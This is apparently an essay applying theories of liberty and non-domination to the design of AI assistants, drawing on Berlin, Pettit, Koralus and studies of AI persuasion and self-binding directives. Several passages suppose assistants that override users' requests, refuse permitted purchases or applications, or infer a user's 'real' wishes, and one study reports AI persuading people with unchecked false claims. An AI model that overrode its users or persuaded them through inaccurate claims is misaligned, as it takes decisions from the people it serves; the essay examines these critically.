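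Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating their results as an objective measure of agency or as a score to maximize. Their study of human raters supports that advice. They asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers, and the raters' agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some raters may have been careless or lacked knowledge, but the low agreement also suggests that people do not share a clear idea of what supporting someone's agency involves.

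In a further test, the researchers ran nine models from 2026 with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company can give an assistant before users talk to it. One prompt told the models to support users' autonomy without taking control of important decisions, and another told them to follow requests directly and efficiently. Scores for leaving important decisions to users averaged 30.1 points higher with the autonomy prompt. The gap was 51.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores for correcting misinformation differed by an average of 2.8 points. Some of the rise came from models following instructions, since the autonomy prompt mentioned important decisions. But for many of these models, a company could add a sentence or two to the system prompt and change how the assistant answers everyone who asks it to decide, and most of those people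 would never see the instruction.

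## Whether non-interference avoids the problem

A designer who scores autonomy has to decide which of a user's wishes are really the user's own. The designer could avoid that decision by building an assistant that only has to refrain from interfering. It would follow the user's instructions, close off nothing she could otherwise do, and not assess how well she governs her life. It would protect her negative liberty but leave her responsible for her own positive liberty.

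### The case for leaving people alone

Suppose a woman lets an assistant run her bank account and tells it to send £500 to her brother, who gambles. An autonomy-maximizing assistant would have to work out whether generosity or guilt motivates her. A non-interfering assistant sends the money without needing a theory of her real self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of negative liberty deny any necessary link between how free people are and what they want. On their view, she is free to send the money if nobody would stop her, whether or not she wants to send it.

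Overrides also stay visible. If fraud rules require the assistant to hold the payment for a day, its log will show an instruction it did not carry out. The delay may save her from a swindler, but it is still a loss of liberty that somebody has to justify, as Berlin wanted. Some philosophers think such losses matter even when they make no practical difference. If the assistant locked her out of her account during a week when she was too ill to use it, she could still object.

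The designer has to decide what counts as interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone trapped at home by a snowdrift that a neighbour could easily clear. Theorists disagree about whether a neighbour who does nothing makes that person unfree or merely fails to help. The dispute matters for an assistant that, like the widower's, controls things its user needs. If its refusals did not count as interference, it could leave its user penniless without breaking its rule, so the designer should count refusals as interference.

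### Whose choices to leave alone

Berlin conceded that people can substitute a supposed real self for the actual one "just as easily" when they start from negative liberty. The woman's assistant could treat guilt as interference, hold back the £500 and record that it had protected her. The supposed self can also be a group. A government that blocks foreign newspapers may say that it is protecting the nation from outside interference, even if most of its citizens want to read them.

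Berlin replies that self-mastery has lent itself more easily to this trick because it already suggests a divided person. That is a claim about political history, and a designer needs something firmer. The designer can require the assistant to carry out what the woman actually tells it to do, so that an inferred wish can't replace a stated one.

Non-interference works until a user's instructions conflict. Suppose that in January she tells the assistant never to let her send her brother money again, and in March she tells it to send him £500. Whichever instruction it follows, it will go against the other. It could always follow the latest one, which requires no view about which is wiser. But then she could never use it to hold herself to an earlier decision, and people who know their own weaknesses often have good reason to do that.

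In *On Liberty*, Mill considered the extreme case of a man who wants to sell himself into slavery, and argued that the law should not enforce the contract. He reasoned that we let a man make his own choices out of regard for his liberty, and because his choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least bearable. A man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that he should be "free not to be free".

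This argument can obscure a loss. Suppose a destitute father wants to sell himself to a rich man for money that would feed his children. If a judge refuses to enforce the sale and says that the father has lost no freedom, because giving up freedom is not an exercise of it, the judge has merely defined freedom so that the father's loss doesn't count. Mill's conclusion has a better defence. The father loses the power to bind himself, but he may still work for the rich man for as long as he likes, and the law won't drag him back if he leaves. The judge can defend that trade-off without any claim about what the father really wants, although the rich man may now offer much less money.

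A designer could treat the woman's January instruction in a similar way. The assistant might wait a week after she asks for the payment, then send it if she still wants it. This would give her some protection against a decision made on a bad evening, without her ever giving up control permanently. How long the assistant should wait depends on how much weight her earlier decision deserves, and she could settle that herself in January.

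### Wanting less

A developer can audit an assistant that follows instructions by counting its refusals, but the count also falls when people stop asking. Suppose a public library's assistant refuses all questions about contraception. It refuses 200 in the first month and none in the sixth, because readers have learned not to ask. If freedom meant being able to do what one wishes, the readers would have become freer even though the library's policy stayed the same.

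People can also do this to themselves, by retreating to the "inner citadel" and giving up whatever wishes the world frustrates. Berlin noticed that teachings that recommend this retreat seemed to flourish when public life was hopeless, as in Greece after the Macedonians overwhelmed its independent democracies, in Rome after the end of the Republic, and in the German states after the Thirty Years War.

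Berlin allowed that self-denial can give people serenity and strength, but he thought it was a "sublime" form of sour grapes and did not see how it could enlarge their liberty. A man who hides from an enemy by locking himself indoors may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but he is less free than if he had beaten the enemy. Taken to its logical end, self-denial leads to suicide, because anyone still alive can be hurt.

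Berlin first defined negative liberty in terms of people's desires, but he gave up that definition because it would let a ruler free his subjects by changing what they wanted. He mentioned the "hidden persuader" and his customers in the same sentence as a tyrant and his subjects, so he was thinking of advertisers as well as dictators.

In a note to the lecture, Berlin instead said that the extent of a person's freedom depends on how many possibilities are open, how easy each one is to take up, how important each is in that person's plan of life, how far other people deliberately open or close them, and how much the person's society values them. By this measure, the library's readers are no freer in the sixth month than in the first, because the assistant would still refuse them if they asked.

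If we measure people's freedom by counting their options, we can detect a ruler who removes an option and then persuades people that they never wanted it, but not someone who leaves every option open and arranges which one they will choose.

### Steering with every door open

Rousseau described this kind of control in *Emile*. He advised the tutor to let his pupil always believe he is the master while the tutor really is, and he thought no subjection was so complete as one that looks like freedom. In one story, a spoiled boy insisted on going for walks whenever he felt like it. Rousseau let him go out alone, but first arranged for a friend to follow at a distance and for the neighbours to wonder aloud where he could be going by himself. Other boys teased him, and he came home much less keen on walking alone.

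Nobody had blocked the boy's way, so he lost no liberty if liberty is measured by the options open to him. But Rousseau had decided before the walk what the boy would want by the end of it.

A defender of negative liberty can answer that the boy was a child, and many liberals make an exception for children's education. If Rousseau had treated an adult this way, the defender could still call it interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes where an obstacle lies from where it comes from. Suppose a man stays at home because he believes his neighbours disapprove of him. The obstacle is in his own mind, but if someone paid the neighbours to act disapproving, it comes from another person. A theory of negative liberty can therefore count manipulation as a constraint that other people impose, without counting every fear or mistake.

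But someone then has to distinguish the beliefs others imposed on a person from those he formed himself. That means examining how his mind works, which a theory of non-interference was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer could avoid most of this examination by regulating only what the assistant does. She could forbid it to lie, stage evidence or hide that a company pays it to recommend something. An auditor could check those rules without deciding anything about the user's real self, and they would prohibit the scene Rousseau staged with the neighbours.

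Non-interference would not rule out an honest nudge. Koralus gives the example of a hurried customer on a food delivery app who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The app shows him a large sign listing what is most popular in his area, and he orders that instead because he worries that he is missing out. The sign is accurate and every restaurant is still available, but he has acted on a worry that he would have dismissed if he had stopped to think.

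Sunstein, who defends nudging, says that public officials must be transparent about it and avoid manipulating people. Koralus thinks AI makes transparency harder because it can nudge each person differently. If everyone sees the same warning label on sugary drinks, they can argue about it together. If one man sees the warning and his neighbour sees nothing, they have no shared experience to complain about. (Republicans have a separate objection, which is that whoever designs the nudges could change them at will.)

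Koralus prefers Socratic questioning to nudging, and illustrates it with a standard philosophical puzzle. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether you would know that it is noon if you had just looked at a stopped watch that happened to show the right time. Your belief would be true and you would have a good reason for it, but you will probably say that you wouldn't know the time, and so give up your definition. The question came from someone else, but you reached the conclusion by your own judgment, and Koralus thinks that makes the new view yours.

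He calls the aim of such questioning "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A judgment is in this equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. The food customer's choice fails this test because his fear of missing out would not survive much questioning. People don't have to examine everything they do to meet the standard. The customer's usual order passes even if he places it without thinking, because reflection would lead him to the same meal.

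The model for the assistant is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student faces the main questions about a subject but does not try to convert her to his own answers. He can do his job well even if she finishes the course disagreeing with him or not knowing what he thinks. Koralus thinks the range of questions should come from communities of inquiry that the user wants to join, and that users should own and control their assistants.

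This is a more attractive way to help someone than inferring her rational will, because she answers the questions herself. But whoever chooses the questions has a good deal of influence. An assistant could ask the woman with the £500 what her brother will spend it on, and never ask how she would feel if he lost his flat. Koralus concedes that asking questions alone does not protect anyone's autonomy, since a sophist can look like a philosopher, and he requires the assistant to aim at the truth. His proposal therefore goes well beyond non-interference, because it includes a view of how people should form their judgments. Because his test uses the word "would", a designer might also skip the conversation and have the assistant predict the woman's answers, which would mean using idealized preferences again.

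### An AI that can out-argue champions

Open argument seems the most respectful way to change someone's mind, and AI has become very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes and without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those from conversations with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

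The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary people recruited online shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

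Forty-three of the debaters then trained for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance, and remained 4.1 points behind. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

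In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

None of these people lost an option, since they could end the conversation after the second exchange and believe or donate whatever they liked. A defender of negative liberty would say that nobody interfered with them, and that we should want people to use argument instead of force. An AI that gives people facts they did not know may even leave them better informed.

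That defence is weaker if people cannot judge what they hear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. The normal AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. The researchers suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have given people less opportunity to think of objections.

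A designer can respond to this without a theory of the real self. She can require accuracy and disclosure, and could also limit how much an assistant writes when it is trying to change someone's mind. The slowed AI suggests that such a limit would work, but it would also frustrate users who want a thorough answer.

The size of the danger is uncertain as well. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. An assistant that someone consults every day might sustain its influence by repetition, but nobody has tested that yet.

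### Counting open doors

An assistant that is supposed to preserve people's options also needs some way to compare them. In *What's wrong with negative liberty*, Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion. London had far more traffic lights than Tirana, and only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, so traffic lights could have stopped Londoners more often than the ban stopped Albanians. By that count, Albania would be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because worship matters much more to people than driving through a junction without stopping. But then measuring negative liberty requires judging which human purposes are important, as defenders of positive liberty do, as well as counting restrictions.

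Berlin could agree with much of this, since his own list included importance. But the list mentions both the person's plan of life and the values of her society, and these can differ. A courier who never prays may lose more from a slow journey across London than from a ban on worship. If we measure importance by the person's own judgment, people who have lost interest in their freedoms will seem to have lost little when someone takes them away. Using society's judgment instead may leave out what a minority cares about.

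The political philosopher Ian Carter measures freedom by counting the combinations of actions that a person could perform, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a restriction on one action can rule out many others. If a man can decide whether to worship on Sunday and then has ten other yes-or-no decisions during the week, such as whether to visit his brother, he has 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible weeks. If the state jails worshippers for a week, he has 1,024 possible weeks if he stays away from church and only one if he goes, for a total of 1,025. A red light that delays him by a minute leaves all 2,048, because he can still do everything on the list afterwards. Britain therefore counts as freer, without any judgment about how much religion matters.

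But the result depends on how the list divides up his life. If we add a twelfth decision, whether to be across the junction by 8:59, he has 4,096 possible weeks. The red light now halves them, which is almost exactly what the ban on worship does. A defender of Albania could keep adding such decisions, and we would need a reason to leave them out. The obvious reason is Taylor's point that they don't matter much.

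Carter's approach answers the example better, by counting every restriction. Taylor's apologist mentions only two kinds. Albania's government also banned people from owning cars, which is partly why the country had few traffic lights, and stopped them from leaving the country or publishing criticism. With these restrictions counted, Britain would probably come out much freer under any reasonable way of dividing up actions. Closer comparisons would still require judging which freedoms matter more. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls gave up on measuring freedom as a whole and argued for protecting a list of specific liberties. A designer could likewise list things an assistant must never block, such as a user's access to her own money, but would have to defend what was on the list.

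### Protecting liberty by interfering

Even if an AI could measure interference perfectly, maximizing total non-interference would sometimes require it to restrain people. Berlin quoted the saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows, and such an AI would restrain the powerful whenever doing so reduced interference overall.

Suppose such an AI controls the locks in a block of flats, and one tenant plans to lock four neighbours in for an hour. If each person's hour of free movement counts as one point, locking him in loses one point and prevents the loss of four. Many people would accept that if his door were the only one the AI could control. But the AI would also lock him in if it estimated only a 30% chance that he would carry out the plan, because that would prevent an expected loss of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points. Seven in ten of the people it confined on that evidence would not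 have locked anyone in.

An AI that maximized negative liberty could also restrict a man for the sake of his own liberty. Suppose he wants to join the army for twelve years, and the AI gives each year of civilian life 100 points for the options that other people leave open to him, and each year under orders 40. He would lose 12 × 60 = 720 points by enlisting, so the AI would refuse to submit his application even if it deducted 300 points for refusing. It would treat him rather like the man who sells himself into slavery, although the army would pay him and let him go at the end. The widower's assistant made the same kind of trade, so replacing positive liberty with negative liberty does not remove the problem.

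The designer can avoid the trade by making non-interference a rule for the assistant's own conduct instead of a total to maximize. The assistant would then submit the man's application, because the rule covers what the assistant does to him, not what his officers may do later. But an AI that followed this rule strictly would also do nothing while one tenant locked in four others, if the only way to stop him was to lock his door. Most people would want an exception for that case, and someone would have to write it and decide how sure the AI must be before it acts. Berlin did not think any formula could settle such conflicts. He wrote that "a practical compromise has to be found", and that people cannot always state their reasons for it clearly, let alone turn them into general rules.

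## Interference that the person controls

If an AI runs the locks in a block of flats, the tenants can come and go only because whoever writes its rules lets them, even if it never locks anyone in. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic rather than the American party, would say that these tenants are already unfree. They define freedom as the absence of domination, and they count even an unused power to interfere as domination. They also hold that interference does not make people unfree if they control it themselves. On this view, an assistant could sometimes refuse a user's request without anybody having to work out what the user really wants, as long as the user kept control of the refusals.

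### The kind master

Suppose a slave has a kind master who lets him work, marry and travel as he pleases. Nobody interferes with him, so by Berlin's definition he has plenty of negative liberty. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the republican view, still calls him unfree, because the master could sell the slave's children tomorrow and answer to nobody. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's phrase for this kind of power, which its holder can use "with impunity and at will".

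Berlin had considered a similar idea. Skinner recalls in the London Review of Books that Berlin asked whether dependent people who demand status might be demanding liberty in some third sense. Berlin decided they were not, because he thought any concept of liberty must include at least the absence of interference. Skinner answers that the English once fought a civil war over the view that dependence alone takes away liberty. In 1642 Charles I made clear he would veto a bill giving Parliament control of the militia. Henry Parker, who wrote for the parliamentary side, argued that if the king could block any law, the English held their lives and liberties "at mere discretion" and were slaves. His argument did not depend on how often the king used his veto.

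Skinner argues that people lose liberty when they are aware of their dependence. People who know that they live at someone's mercy flatter him, keep their opinions to themselves and avoid anything he might take as a challenge. On this view, a slave who wrongly believed that his master had freed him would not be restricted. Pettit would still call that slave unfree, because the master has power over him whether he knows it or not. Pettit's version suits AI better, since few users know what an assistant's developer could change.

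The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a theory of non-interference can already explain what is wrong with the slave's position. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they hold that how free people are now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with them later. Carter's method of counting combinations of actions shows how this works. Suppose the slave decides each Sunday whether to criticize his master at breakfast and whether to walk into town afterwards, which gives him four possible Sundays. If there is a 90% chance that the master would lock up a critic, there is only a 10% chance that the slave could criticize him and then walk into town. The slave therefore has 3.1 possible Sundays instead of 4, which explains why he keeps quiet. If the master would never lock him up for anything he said, the slave has all four, and Carter and Kramer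 would see no loss of freedom.

Pettit replies, according to the philosopher Jonah Goldwater, that a slave is unfree by definition, not just likely to be unfree. On this view, a person either has the status of a free person or lacks it. Pettit also argues against Berlin from Berlin's own view that a man can't make himself free by wanting less. Pettit thinks that a slave can't make himself free by charming his master either. Hamilton quotes Pettit as adding to Berlin's image of open doors the requirement "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door".

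The point about charm is weaker than it looks, because Carter already counts the need to be charming as a loss of freedom. A slave who has to be charming cannot both be rude and walk into town. The two theories disagree only about a master who would not interfere whatever the slave did, and such masters must be rare. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter, 2008) considers whether the two theories reach equivalent judgements about freedom, either because they describe the same thing or because power and interference usually go together.

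Pettit's appeal to status is also incomplete, since calling the slave unfree by definition does not tell us what he has lost. The best answer is that he has no remedy. If his master's temper changes, or the master dies and leaves him to a cruel son, he has nobody to complain to and no means of complaining. One might prefer to call this a loss of standing. Niko Kolodny analyses such relations as subordination, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares the two ideas and defends his own. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer may force him to concede that domination does not limit people's freedom if they think it consistent with their own best interests. That would be awkward for anyone applying his theory to AI, because it would imply that domination by an assistant does not limit the freedom of users who trust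 it completely.

The republican test avoids Berlin's problem in one important respect. We can decide whether a slave is dominated by asking what he could do if his master tried to stop him, without having to discover the slave's real self. A master who claimed to do only what the slave's rational self would want would still dominate him, even if the claim were true.

### The key to the drinks cupboard

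Pettit also claims that people can suffer interference without being dominated. In his example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and arranges to get it back only at a day's notice. When the man asks for the key that night, the friend refuses. The friend is interfering, but on terms that the man set and can end the next day, so Pettit does not think the friend is imposing his own will. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) uses a cabinet of candy in its version of the example.

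The man does not have to supervise the friend constantly to stay in control. Schmidt borrows Pettit's comparison with riding a horse. A rider who pulls on the reins is in control. So is a rider who leaves them slack because the horse is already going the right way, and so is one who doesn't mind where it goes but could turn it if he began to mind. Schmidt also distinguishes control from consent. If the man had given away the key for good, he would have consented to his friend's power once and then lost all control over it.

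Pettit puts the point less carefully elsewhere. Hamilton quotes him saying that an alcoholic "may thank you" for locking up the cupboard, and explains that the lock leaves the alcoholic better off by protecting his ability to choose sobriety. But a person can be thankful for interference without controlling it, and Fichte expected thanks from everybody he compelled. The alcoholic has control because he handed over the key himself and can ask for it back.

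Some critics argue that even the man with the cupboard loses some freedom. On the strictly negative view that Moen discusses, people are free to do something only if nobody prevents them, and the friend is preventing the man from having a drink. Goldwater argues that when republicans describe people as free despite interference, especially by government regulations, the interference is real but protects them from something worse.

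The critics seem right about this. The man cannot have a drink at eleven, and a friend who told him he had lost nothing would be making the official's mistake. Republicans can concede the loss and keep most of what is attractive in their view. The friend can say, "Yes, I'm stopping you. You asked me to, and you can have the key tomorrow." That is a good justification for the interference, and it doesn't require him to claim that the man secretly wants to stay sober tonight.

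### Who holds the key to an assistant

Hamilton applies the idea of domination to the algorithms behind advertising and social media. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window, because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise for his partner. Nobody has blocked him, but he changes his behaviour to avoid what the algorithm might do, much as the slave flatters his master. Hamilton thinks an analysis based on negative liberty would miss this, but Carter's would not, because the man can't both shop openly and keep his secret.

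Another of Hamilton's cases supports the republicans more strongly. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton allows that this decision may have been reasonable. But a private company made it, and voters had no say in whether such a candidate could run. The republican complaint applies even if the decision was reasonable, just as it applies to a master who is kind.

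Personal assistants give their developers the same kind of power. The widower's assistant may do everything he asks, but its developer could change how it responds without consulting him. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that if an AI's rules coerce its users, the coercer is whoever set the rules, and the AI is only the means. This also answers an argument by Sparks and Jayaram, which Hamilton discusses, that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own. A bank's loan algorithm may be less capricious than a bank manager, but Sparks and Jayaram add that customers must be able to challenge its decisions, since it might otherwise transmit the will of the people who made it.

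In reply to the republican objection to nudging, Schmidt argues that to control a power that steers people and leaves their options open, the public must be able to see the power and change how officials use it. Announcing a general policy would not be enough, because a government could announce that it was using subliminal messages to reduce drinking and nobody would be able to tell when they were receiving one. Requiring everybody to notice every nudge would be too strict. Schmidt instead proposes that a "watchful person" should be able to detect a particular nudge, and understand its purpose, with reasonable effort.

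He thinks that governments can usually meet this standard and that the uncontrolled power lies mainly with private companies, which rarely explain their marketing to the people it affects. He therefore wants public rules to contain them, though sometimes the threat of regulation would be enough. A government might replace a company's design, as it does when it requires plain cigarette packets. It might also make internet firms use stricter default privacy settings, or add its own warning labels to food.

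Assistants do poorly by Schmidt's standard. A watchful shopper can see that a supermarket has put the sweets by the till, but the smoker could notice that an assistant had left out a tobacconist only by comparing its answer with those other people received. An auditor with access to many conversations could make that comparison, so the developer would have to let one check on her behalf.

### Leaving, appealing and voting

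The simplest protection against an assistant's refusals is being able to go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that will not buy meat because its rules forbid it. They think its user is no more coerced than a vegan supermarket's customer, as long as she can easily use another assistant or do the shopping herself. The refusal becomes coercive if the law or common practice makes that assistant the standard way to shop, so that she could get meat only with great difficulty. They therefore want safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all follow the same values.

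Being able to leave an assistant greatly weakens the impersonation step, though it doesn't prevent it. If an assistant refuses to order cigarettes and tells the smoker that she really wants to quit, she can order them somewhere else and ignore the assistant if it keeps describing her choice as a symptom. This protection fails if she never learns that the assistant has left something out, or if every other assistant follows the same rule. Leaving may also be too hard. Hamilton observes that avoiding Google's data collection would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, and that people who give up social media still live under politicians its users elected. An assistant that has managed someone's money and medical appointments for ten years could be as hard to leave as a family doctor in a remote village.

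Suppose instead that the smoker can appeal against the refusal. How much this helps her depends largely on what the appeal panel asks. If it asks whether a rational smoker would want to quit, it will repeat the assistant's reasoning with more authority. If it asks what she requested and whether any rule entitled the assistant to refuse, it will have to treat her words as her own, which stops the impersonation step. Hamilton's proposals that platforms explain their recommendations and make them easier to override would help her in the same way, because she could correct the assistant without proving she was being rational.

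Republican theorists can inadvertently reintroduce the idea of a real self. Skinner describes arbitrary power as power that can interfere with people without having to consider their interests. If considering their interests were enough to make power acceptable, whoever decided what those interests were could play the same role as Berlin's official. Pettit's man with the cupboard is safer, because his friend must return the key when the man gives notice, even if the friend thinks returning it would be bad for him.

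Suppose a majority passes a law that forbids assistants to order cigarettes. On the republican account that Schmidt sets out, a law need not dominate people who never agreed to it, as long as all citizens share control of the government equally and can contest its decisions through elections, courts and campaigning organizations. This is a better arrangement than Rousseau's, which gave nobody the authority to stop the assembly. But an outvoted smoker, with one vote among millions, still lacks the control that the man has over his friend, who must give back the key when he asks.

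Two critics have pressed this point. Christopher McMahon argued that if following the right procedure makes interference non-arbitrary, then anything a government decides by that procedure will count as non-arbitrary. The government could then tell the smoker that the ban dominates nobody, whatever it contained. Pettit answers him in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006). Thomas Simpson argued that a people strong enough to control the state must also be strong enough to dominate each of its members. Constant had said something similar about Rousseau's sovereign. Lovett and Pettit reject Simpson's charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*.

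Steingrüber and Baum raise further problems for letting the people affected by an AI decide its rules. Any way of voting or deliberating rests on values, such as equality, that some of those people may reasonably reject. What everybody could accept may be too little to regulate an AI effectively, and anything more would have to be imposed on those who disagree. They also point out that Condorcet's theorem is an awkward defence of voting, because it assumes there is a right answer, and people often turn to a vote when they doubt that there is one.

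Public control can still limit the harm of a bad rule, because voters can repeal it and officials have to give reasons for it in the meantime. But public control does not stop officials from telling the smoker that the ban carries out her own deeper will. They could as easily say that most voters wanted to restrict her, and that she is free to campaign against the ban.

### Agreeing to coercion in advance

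In all these cases somebody else has supplied the person's consent. People can also give their own consent in advance. Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He told them to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go, and they did so when he begged.

Psychiatrists and lawyers call some arrangements of this kind Ulysses contracts, or self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) explains that a person with a severe illness that comes and goes can write a directive telling clinicians to overrule any refusal of treatment during a future episode. Campaigners and clinicians have promoted the idea since the 1970s, and some places in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for it in law.

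Gergel and colleagues studied what people who might write such directives think of them. In autumn 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder completed it. One question asked whether it was a good idea for people to have their care plans respected "even if they no longer agree" during an episode of illness. Of these respondents, 77% thought it definitely or probably was, 13% were neutral and 10% were against.

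The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 of these people, 82% of whom were in favour. Of the supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, while far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. One, who had given staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." A third of the 565 had been compulsorily detained, and the share was higher among supporters (36%) than among opponents (25%).

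Of the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, for example that a directive might be out of date by the time it applied. Forty per cent said their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell, and the same proportion thought overruling them would violate their rights or show a lack of respect. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and felt happy and productive then, but expected a psychiatrist would try to talk them into accepting treatment anyway.

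The survey is good evidence that many people with the illness want to be able to bind themselves, but the exact percentages deserve less weight. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, even counting a parallel version for carers, and most of the 565 were white British women. The question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It was also about respecting a care plan and did not mention forced treatment. And people who fill in an online questionnaire are presumably mostly well at the time, so the answers largely reflect the views people hold when well, which is when they would do the binding.

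### When the later self says no

Suppose a woman has written a directive asking for hospital treatment if she becomes manic. Six months later she is manic and tells the doctor she has changed her mind. The doctor now has two conflicting instructions from the same person, like the assistant whose user told it in January never to pay her brother and in March to pay him. The directive would be useless if the doctor always followed the latest instruction, but always following the directive would stop the woman from revoking it even when she is well.

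Most survey respondents seemed to assume a rule between these two, on which a directive takes effect only once its author has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has this capacity if they can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. An unwise decision does not by itself prove a lack of capacity. Like Christman's theory of autonomy, the test concerns how someone decides, not what they choose. Gergel and colleagues note that other writers have proposed applying a directive whenever the danger becomes great enough, because it expresses the person's long-term values, or even if the person still has full capacity.

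The rule about long-term values comes closest to Berlin's idea of a real self, but the idea also appears in many of the survey answers. One person wrote that suicidal thoughts during an episode seem to be "my true desires", and wanted clinicians to treat the advance plan as the "true wishes" instead. Like the driver who longs to give up smoking, this person has divided themselves into a part that should rule and a part that should obey.

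A doctor who follows the woman's directive still does not take the impersonation step. He does not have to guess what a wiser version of her would say, because she has told him what to do in exactly this situation, perhaps after going through it several times. He is choosing between two things she said, and she told him in advance which to choose. Rousseau's outvoted citizen and the smoker never gave anyone such an instruction.

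The appeal to a real self can return when the doctor judges that she has lost capacity. If he treats her refusal as proof of incapacity, she can never withdraw her consent, like the man whose struggles the health officer blamed on his lower self. Twelve people in the survey worried about how anyone would confirm that capacity was really impaired. The doctor needs evidence that doesn't depend on her disagreeing with him, such as signs she listed herself in the directive. For example, she might have written that he should disregard her objections once she has gone four nights without sleep and has started giving away her savings.

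Even then he is coercing her, because her refusal is as much her own as the directive is. An honest doctor would tell her that he is treating her against her present will because she asked him to, and that she can revoke the directive when she recovers. If she renews it, her approval is better evidence than the gratitude Fichte counted on, because she had already approved before anyone compelled her. The person who enjoys being manic needs a different protection. No test of capacity can settle whether mania is worth having, so any directive must be their own, written without pressure from a psychiatrist or a controlling family.

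### Limits that users set for assistants

Some assistants let users ask for less help than they could have. OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025 that guides students through a problem with questions and hints, where the ordinary assistant might simply give the answer. Students could switch it off at any time. Because the assistant always follows the latest instruction, it never has to decide which of a student's wishes is the real one. But a student who turns study mode on because she knows she gives up too easily can still give up by turning it off.

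A developer could offer a stricter version that takes a day to switch off. Suppose the student chooses it on Monday, and on Thursday night she demands a full answer to an exercise due the next morning. The assistant refuses. By Pettit's test it does not dominate her, because she set the terms and can end them. But it is still withholding help she wants now, with less justification than the doctor has, because the student has not lost the capacity to decide. The people in the survey mostly defended self-binding on the ground that illness distorts their thinking, so their support does not extend to someone who is merely tired and has changed her mind. She may even be right to change it, if her teacher has replaced the exercise with one she hasn't been taught to do. A one-day delay that she chose is fairly easy to defend, but a term-long lock would need an exception for cases like this.

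If the assistant decided for itself when to apply the lock, it would bring back the impersonation step by replacing the student's instruction with a prediction of what she wants. It might infer from her good intentions on Monday that she would want a lock she never asked for. Or she might cancel the lock properly on Wednesday, and the assistant might treat the cancellation as the weakness she had wanted protection from. The developer can prevent this by tying the lock to conditions that nobody has to interpret, such as a date, a sum of money or the word of a friend she has named.

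The student can also open another company's assistant. By Steingrüber and Baum's reasoning, the refusal therefore doesn't coerce her, but the lock may not work either, whereas Ulysses had no other crew to untie him. If companies agreed to enforce one another's locks, the student could bind herself more effectively, but everyone would lose the ability to switch assistants easily, which makes an unwanted refusal harmless.

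Ulysses's sailors also took their orders from him, whereas the assistant follows rules that its developer can change. The developer might lengthen the delay after she has chosen it, or remove the lock because students who use it spend less time with the product. To control the lock as the man controls his cupboard, she would need a right to keep the terms she agreed to, and to end them at the notice she chose, whatever the developer later decided.
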